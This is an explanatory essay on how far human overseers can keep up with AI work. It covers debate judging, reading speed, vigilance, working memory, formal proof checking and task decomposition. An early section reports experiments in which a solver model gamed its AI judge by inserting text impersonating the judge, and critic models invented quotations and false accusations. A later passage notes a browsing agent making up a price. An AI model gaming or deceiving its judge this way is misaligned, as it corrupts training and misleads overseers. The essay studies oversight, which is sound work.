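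No published randomised trial appears to have given some judges of AI debates training and others none. Liu and colleagues proposed checklists and rubrics but did not test them. Everyone in their study did a practice round with feedback, and all the judges in the 2023 study had scores and review sessions, so neither study can show what effect the preparation had.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If training raised accuracy from 58% to 65% and each person judged one debate, researchers would need about 760 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They would need far fewer if each person judged ten or twenty debates. They would also need to put rhetoric on the honest side in some debates, on the dishonest side in others, and on both or neither in the rest. Otherwise a course that only taught people to vote against florid language could look like a success.

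### Debaters trained against a fixed judge

Trained judges would eventually face debaters whose training rewards them for winning. No experiment has yet trained AI debaters extensively against human judges, because this would take far more verdicts than people could supply. Researchers use an AI judge instead, and they usually don't update it while the debaters train.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether debate also protects the judge from exploitation during longer training. A Gemini model played two roles, solving mathematics problems in one and criticising the solutions in the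 other. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was correct. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It often inserted text that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%) and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

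The protection depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

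A weaker judge led to worse behaviour. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the solver also began using capital letters and making accusations.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen with a human judge. A person would probably not be taken in by a solution just because it contains a claim that it has been approved. But long answers may well sway people too, since length had the largest estimated effect in Liu and colleagues' study. Mathematics also has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to tell from sound reasoning in subjects without them. People could adapt as debaters learned new tricks, which a fixed judge can't do. That advantage would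 shrink if developers trained an AI judge to imitate human verdicts, as Michael and colleagues proposed, because debaters could then exploit that judge until people updated it.

One finding about AI judges looks more useful for training people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was added, taking its objections as testimony. The critic's advantage and the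 judge's checking always occurred together, so the results don't show which mattered more. The same team's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds a test on mathematics and concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability, much as Irving and Askell conjectured about people.

People could learn to check an objection before counting it, and a trial could measure whether they do. The other condition depends on the critic, and AI critics will probably satisfy it more easily as they improve.

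Kenton and colleagues also found signs that the judge can limit how well a good critic learns. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the true verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what would convince it. If people are similar, a judge who responds reliably to good evidence would catch more errors and make debaters easier to train. But these experiments only weakened the judge or left it unchanged, and did not train it to judge better.

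## Limits of reading speed and sustained attention

Debate can reduce a dispute to a few pages, but an overseer still has to read them and stay alert through hundreds like them. AI systems write far faster than people read. If practice could greatly speed up reading or stop attention from fading, one overseer could cover much more of a system's work.

### How fast people read

Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most people read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. The older figure of 300 comes from a survey of 12,000 American students, described in *Does the mean adequately represent reading performance?* Readers speed up to find a particular word and slow down to memorise.

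Overseers will usually read more slowly than these averages, because researchers tend to measure reading speed on easy texts. In *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, for example, people read paragraphs of about 150 words that were no harder than a newspaper. Few people could find a mistake in a proof or a program while reading at that pace.

Speed-reading courses promise to double or triple normal reading speed. Keith Rayner and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that people who read that much faster understand less. In one experiment they describe, graduates of a speed-reading course read at about 700 words a minute, untrained skimmers at about 600, and normal readers at about 240. The normal readers understood the most. The graduates did slightly better than the skimmers on the gist of easy passages,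 but no better on details or difficult passages.

Memory and comprehension limit reading speed more than eye movements do. In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate*, Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) flashed words at people one after another. People managed about 1,200 words a minute when the task isolated decoding, but 800 when there were more words than short-term memory could hold. Understanding an argument takes longer still, because readers have to connect its sentences and sometimes look back.

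Skimming is a sensible way to decide which parts of a report to read properly, but a skimmer can easily miss a fault, which may be as small as one wrong number. Skimmers also can no longer rely on good writing as a sign of careful work. Reviewers of scientific papers used to do this, but Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that AI can now produce long, polished text with little effort. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, and expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers.

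### Three hundred years of reading

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Assume, purely for illustration, that each agent wrote 10,000 words an hour. Together they would have written

10,000 agents × 88 hours × 10,000 words an hour = 8.8 billion words

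At 238 words a minute, one person would need about 616,000 hours to read all this, or 308 working years of 2,000 hours each. Doubling that speed with no loss of understanding would still leave 154 working years. About 7,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep up with the agents as they wrote. Even if the agents had written only a tenth as much, one person reading at 238 words a minute would need 31 working years.

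Nobody had to read it all to know that the theorem is true, because a computer checked the proof. But that check doesn't show how the agents behaved during those 88 hours, and most AI work comes with no proof to check. Overseers can read a sample or give the reading to another AI system, which reduces how much they have to read but doesn't increase how much they can read.

### Ten bits a second

A similar limit may apply to nearly everything people do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, enough to pick out one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist, for example, could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

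The calculation starts from a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words a second × 5 letters a word × 1 bit a letter = 10 bits a second

A difference counts only if it changes the outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing the same key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same.

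Finger speed might have explained the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of perception and memory. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A record-holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second, and another who memorised a pack of cards took in 17.7. By the same method, Steve Faloon, who memorised random digits presented at one a second, took in about 3.3 bits a second. Even after years of practice, these champions' rates were evidently not far from 10 bits a second.

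Rates differ more between tasks than one would expect from the round estimate. Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, speech at 39, and listening to English at 13. Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words.

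Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit. Even Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in faster communication with the brain, doesn't deny that people are slow. On its website, Angle writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second across many tasks.

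For an overseer facing billions of words, it makes little difference whether the limit is 10 bits a second or 40. Neither rate can be converted into a number of outputs judged per hour. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries at most one bit, so at 10 bits a second a person could in principle give ten verdicts a second. But nearly all the time goes into working out which verdict is right, and how long that takes depends on the subject and on how much the overseer already knows.

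### Why watchers miss things

People are bad at watching for occasional signs of trouble, so overseers can't rely on this to make up for limited reading speed. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In an experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and after that they got only slightly worse. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

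Some of the decline is a change in the response criterion, meaning that people who have seen nothing for a while need more evidence before they respond. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity can also fall when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past while trying to remember what the agent is allowed to do seems to face both conditions.

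People miss rare targets even when they are not tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task loosely modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the regular workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

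If an AI system improves and its error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, reviewers will see a fault in one of every thousand outputs instead of one in ten, and will probably be more likely to miss it. The exact percentages from these experiments may not apply to overseers, because the experiments used clocks and pictures, and reading an argument is more engaging than watching a pointer.

### Breaks, feedback, training and test cases

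Mackworth found two remedies for the decline in accuracy during long watches, and both still look sound. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Telling people after each signal whether they had caught or missed it also largely prevented the decline. Breaks are easy to provide, but feedback is harder because the employer would already have to know which outputs were faulty, which is what the overseers are there to find out.

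The best evidence that people can train their attention comes from meditation. Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 60 people either to a three-month retreat, with about five hours of meditation a day, or to a waiting list. Those on the retreat got better at telling short lines from slightly longer ones and at keeping this up over a long test. The researchers suggest that once people could see the difference more easily, watching for it took less effort. The waiting-list group had no comparable activity, so expectation may explain part of the gain. The training also took about 450 hours, which is a lot to ask of an employee, and nobody has tested whether it improves people's ability to review AI output.

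People still tend to miss rare targets after ordinary job training, and Wolfe and colleagues found the same problem in newly trained airport screeners. In 2007 they tried several ways to reduce these misses, and most failed. The one that worked was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received full feedback. For a while afterwards, people kept the more suitable response criterion they had adopted during the burst. They were readier to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects, so they also raised more false alarms.

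Airports use a related method. Software projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener which were fake. An oversight team could plant known faults in the same way. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, adding 20 planted faults to every 1,000 outputs raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.1% to about 2%, with only 2% more reading. The team can also use the planted faults to measure its catch rate and give reviewers the feedback that real work lacks. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted faults, especially if they are cruder than the model's own mistakes.

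### How many agents one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula in 2003 for the number of robots that one operator can manage, and it applies equally well to software agents:

number of machines = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The extra one is the machine that the operator is dealing with while the others work.

| Time alone | Time per intervention | Agents per person |
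|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 13 |
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 4 |
| 1 hour | 42 minutes | 2.4 |

In the second row, a technique that halves the time each intervention takes nearly doubles the number of agents an overseer can supervise. The third row shows that greater independence doesn't help if the agent leaves proportionally more work to review. The last row is for an overseer who reads all 10,000 words an agent writes in an hour. It assumes the agent waits during the reading. If it kept writing, the overseer could keep up with only one agent.

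If one person had supervised all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents and spent a minute on each intervention, each agent would have run alone for almost seven days between interventions. The whole project took less than four days, and a person working day and night for 88 hours could have checked 5,280 agents once each.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to the formula, because several machines may need help at once and an operator takes time to recall what each one was doing. If this adds two minutes to every five-minute intervention, the limit in the first row falls from seven agents to about five. The formula also treats a hurried approval as equal to a careful review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. Sending more actions for approval eventually makes the simulated system less safe, but this is weak evidence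 about real overseers because the result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed.

### What people do when they supervise software agents

Developers seldom watch their agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that most focused their effort before and after the run. Beforehand, they limited what the agent could do, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. Afterwards, they reviewed the result, often using shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, while others skimmed. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing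 every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

These shortcuts save a lot of reading, but they can fail, as simple tests did for Wen and colleagues' students. Some developers checked more closely, including one who read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small jobs, so their habits may not suit agents that now work alone for a day.

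In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating.

A clearer display might let people find errors without reading so much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explored this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent that browses the web and presents a long record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up a youth price when it could not find one, and only three of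 the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

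For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each person judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface and had about five minutes per answer. The number of wrong answers caught is calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
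| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy comes to two judgements out of 48. In both, someone using the original interface had rejected a correct answer. People caught errors sooner with the new interface, though with so few participants the true effect on speed could be zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error. One possible reason is that the interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. Training could teach people to distrust the ticks, but they would then have to check the evidence themselves, which would use up the time the interface saved.

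*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where code output grew faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed, and by the following April they had. The total number of changes roughly tripled compared with early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share of changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

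The number of changes without human review grew more than these shares suggest, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and engineers merged the same share. This is some evidence that lighter review did no immediate harm, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects, including code that will be hard to maintain. The figures also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Its reviewers did not closely examine more code than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

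## Limits on how much a person can hold in mind at once

An overseer with time to read everything would still miss some faults, because a fault may be visible only to someone who considers several facts together. Working memory limits how many facts a person can relate at once, and the trials of n-back exercises give little hope that practice enlarges it.

### About four chunks

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) made seven the best-known figure for how many items people can hold in mind. Nelson Cowan argues in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. People seem to manage more when they can group the items or silently repeat them, as many do with a telephone number. Steve Faloon had trouble keeping more than about four groups of digits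 in order, which fits Cowan's estimate.

Psychologists disagree about what produces the limit. Cowan proposes that attention can hold only a few items, while other memories last briefly without attention and then fade. Some researchers doubt that short-term memory is a separate system. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* contrasts Cowan's view with an influential model in which different parts of the mind store different kinds of information, such as words and images. If that model is right, an overseer might hold more by keeping part of a problem in words and part in a diagram, though the gain would probably be small if Cowan is right instead.

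### How many variables a person can relate

Holding four things in mind is easier than working out how they affect one another. Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is a two-way interaction because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If that difference between the flavours depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way.

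The 30 participants were academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data. They completed a written description of each interaction shown in bar charts. A four-way interaction takes 16 bars to draw, and so do two three-way interactions, so the researchers could compare problems with the same number of bars but different numbers of variables to relate at once. People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones.

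In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford said that an overloaded worker may give up or, more seriously, simplify the task and make the wrong decision. An overseer who did this might not notice, because the simplified version would seem to make sense. Subject knowledge does not reliably prevent overload. In an earlier interview with the university (1998), Halford said that overloaded operators typically have all the knowledge and skill they need but can't integrate so much information in one decision.

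The experiment was small, and it did not test whether weeks of practice would have helped. The researchers also chose problems that people could not easily break into parts, and such problems are unusual outside a laboratory. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by writing symbols down and handling a few at once, so Halford went too far in saying that we could not understand a five-dimensional world.

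### Five rules that cannot all hold

Suppose an AI system has to schedule five maintenance jobs on a hospital's computers, each on either Saturday or Sunday. Jobs 1 and 2 can't share a day, and neither can 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 1. The system reports that its schedule obeys all five rules.

An overseer who compares the rules two at a time will find no conflict. Any four of the rules can be satisfied together, but not all five. If job 1 runs on Saturday, then job 2 must run on Sunday, job 3 on Saturday, job 4 on Sunday and job 5 on Saturday, the same day as job 1. The same clash occurs if job 1 runs on Sunday.

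This is easy to work out on paper, because each step needs only one rule and the day of the previous job. In real work, the overseer also has to find the five rules that matter. A plan with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs to compare but about 2.1 million sets of five. A computer could find the clash almost instantly, but only because these rules are precise. If the plan rested on 50 assumptions scattered through a report in ordinary English, someone would first have to state them exactly.

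### Why experts can manage more, and when they can't

Experts work within the limit by writing things down and by learning larger chunks. Miller called one form of chunking "recoding". Someone who has learned to read binary digits in threes can remember 101000100111 as 5047, which is four items instead of 12. A mathematician can treat an idea that once took months to learn as a single item in an argument. Learning many such ideas takes years, and they help only with arguments that use them.

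AI-generated mathematics now contains ideas that nobody has had the chance to learn. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the AI's argument "invents a completely new bizarre code" that was neither the long code nor the short code, two constructions that specialists already knew. Her expertise let her see at once that the construction was new, but she had no existing chunk for it.

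Poor writing added to the difficulty. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two of the central claims, it pieced them together from statements throughout the paper. Her account doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar ideas and how much from poor writing, which is much easier to fix.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

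On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, had no accompanying paper, and was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages.

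In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result. Two of these programs come with their own proof that they can't accept a false proof. None of these steps required anyone to understand the argument.

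A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already written and vetted a Lean version of it. Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this version could pass the checker. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass.

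Other statements are much harder to check. An AI system has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries. A reader must work through about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the theorem's statement, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right. He also found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files released with OpenAI's October papers don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI had not claimed that they did.

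A successful check doesn't show that a written explanation is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it relied on a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have thought the original was sound.

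Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. An overseer faces the same problem when an AI system supplies both a result that passes its tests and a readable account of how it got there, because the tests support only the result and the account has to be checked separately.

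### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede separate a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could construct an enormous proof without understanding its main ideas. They don't think intelligibility is enough on its own, since an inspiring argument with gaps can also hold a field back. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a proof people can follow lets them check a claim for themselves without having to trust anyone. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them.

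The Association for Human Mathematics says in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because long human proofs don't meet that standard either and are seldom checked as thoroughly as this one.

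In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, with a readable proof about the Euler equations first and the Riemann proof last. In a September post, Tao (2026) had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer would make little difference to practical work such as weather forecasting, so most of the problem's value lies in what people learn while solving it.

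An overseer has less reason than a mathematician to value understanding for its own sake. A checked proof of the right statement is enough to establish that a theorem is true. But the overseer must understand a result to decide what it is good for, whether it makes something dangerous possible, or what the AI system should work on next.

### Asking authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has begun to test whether authors understand the work they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their results. For the 2027 conference, each person may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers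 may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers should use it to "support, not replace" their own judgement.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and why the problem matters. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should show the authors' own understanding, though they may use AI to prepare it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

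STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members divided up the videos, which average 25 minutes, each member would spend about seven hours watching, much less time than checking the papers would take. The committee calls the rules an experiment, and there are no results yet. Their obvious weakness is that an author can rehearse a talk that an AI system has largely written. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. An oversight team could similarly have reviewers explain an AI system's work to a colleague, and answer questions about it, before they approve it.

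### Questions without a formal check

Most oversight questions are less well defined than a theorem. A computer can often check part of the work, but not the most important part.

| Work under review | What a computer can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
| A program | Whether it meets a written specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
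| A safety test of a new model | Whether the statistics are correct | Whether the test would reveal the behaviour it is looking for |
| An agent's plan for a company | Whether it stays within listed permissions | Whether its consequences are acceptable |
| Advice on a public policy | Whether the figures match their sources | Whether the policy is fair and likely to work |

The judgements in the last column are also the most likely to involve many interacting conditions. For instance, whether an agent's plan is acceptable may depend on the company's contracts, its customers, the law and what other agents are doing. Someone could write more of these conditions into a formal specification, but a longer specification is harder to check, as with the 5,600 lines of definitions.

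### The case for changing the brain

If practice doesn't enlarge working memory, perhaps only a biological intervention could. The essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues more broadly for human intelligence amplification, which means making people more intelligent, for example by genetic methods. It argues that humanity lacks the ideas it needs to make advanced AI safe, and that finding them takes intelligence. It responds to the objection that people need wisdom more than intelligence by arguing that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, with no clear limit on how well someone could do them.

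The essay also applies the reversal test from philosophy. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. Raising it would therefore probably help, though the essay acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

None of this shows that enhancement would raise the limit on how many variables a person can relate. Halford's participants were academics, and they still failed with five variables, so an enhanced person might have to be well outside the usual human range to do much better. Even then the benefit could be modest, because someone who could relate six yes-or-no conditions instead of four would cover 64 combinations instead of 16, while a fault that depends on 20 conditions involves over a million combinations.

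Enhancement is also too slow. A child born in 2027 after genetic selection would be 25 in 2052 and would still need training. A treatment for adults could work sooner, but it would first have to be developed and then go through years of trials. According to the essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way out of the danger, but he assumes that people have already delayed the most advanced AI.

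Others would rely on external aids. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post predicting that people will eventually understand the new proofs and write enlightening versions of them. The post also mentions someone who asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) likewise proposes using AI to improve human understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

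External aids are the more promising answer, because they exist now and improve along with AI. They let one judge or several consider a few conditions at a time, as long as the problem is divided in the right places. But an AI system will often divide the problem and write the explanation, and it may leave out a condition that matters. In mathematics, people can ask for a formal version of the clearer argument and check that too. An overseer who reads a clear summary of an agent's plan for a company can't do this, and must compare at least some of the summary with the original plan.

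## Making a few human judgements cover a large amount of AI work

The limits on reading and working memory would matter much less if someone could reduce a large piece of AI work to a few short claims, because an overseer judging one short claim doesn't need to read billions of words or keep 20 conditions in mind. Overseers can split the work into parts, have two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to a single step, check a random sample, or have an AI critic point out likely faults. Each of these methods can leave people less to judge, but some require every judgement to be extremely reliable.

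### Splitting a question into parts

Suppose an AI system recommends that a hospital switch to a cheaper drug. Someone lists the claims that would together justify the switch, such as that the new drug works as well as the current one and is safe to take with other medicines. They then split any claim too big for one person to check. Different people judge the smallest claims, and their verdicts combine into an answer to the original question. Nobody has to understand the whole argument, but there may be many claims to judge. If every claim is split into five, three rounds produce 125 small claims.

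Mistakes also accumulate. If the conclusion depends on 20 claims and judges get each one wrong 5% of the time, all 20 verdicts will be right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). One remedy is to have three people judge each claim and take a majority vote. If each person errs independently at a rate e, the majority errs at a rate of

3e²(1 − e) + e³

because at least two of the three must be wrong.

| Error rate of one judge | All 20 verdicts right | Error rate of a majority of three | All 20 majority verdicts right |
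|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.03% | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.7% | 86% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 22% | 1% |

Voting helps good judges far more than poor ones here, and a shared bias removes the benefit. Real judges share some of their mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes were right 80.6% of the time, with an average of five or six ratings per sentence. Five judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 90%.

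An AI system will often split the work into subtasks, and it may leave people little to decide. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to people. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

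Across all questions, panels of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, they were right 21.8% of the time with the help and 36.2% without it. The study did not isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate can spare people from judging every part of an AI's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI programmer that has written a large change to a program and an AI reviewer that checks it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which uses a software library. The programmer cites the library's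 documentation, the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, and the human judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little a judge could read and still decide correctly. For yes-or-no questions, it defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and the debaters' messages that a judge must read to reach the right answer, whatever the dishonest debater does.

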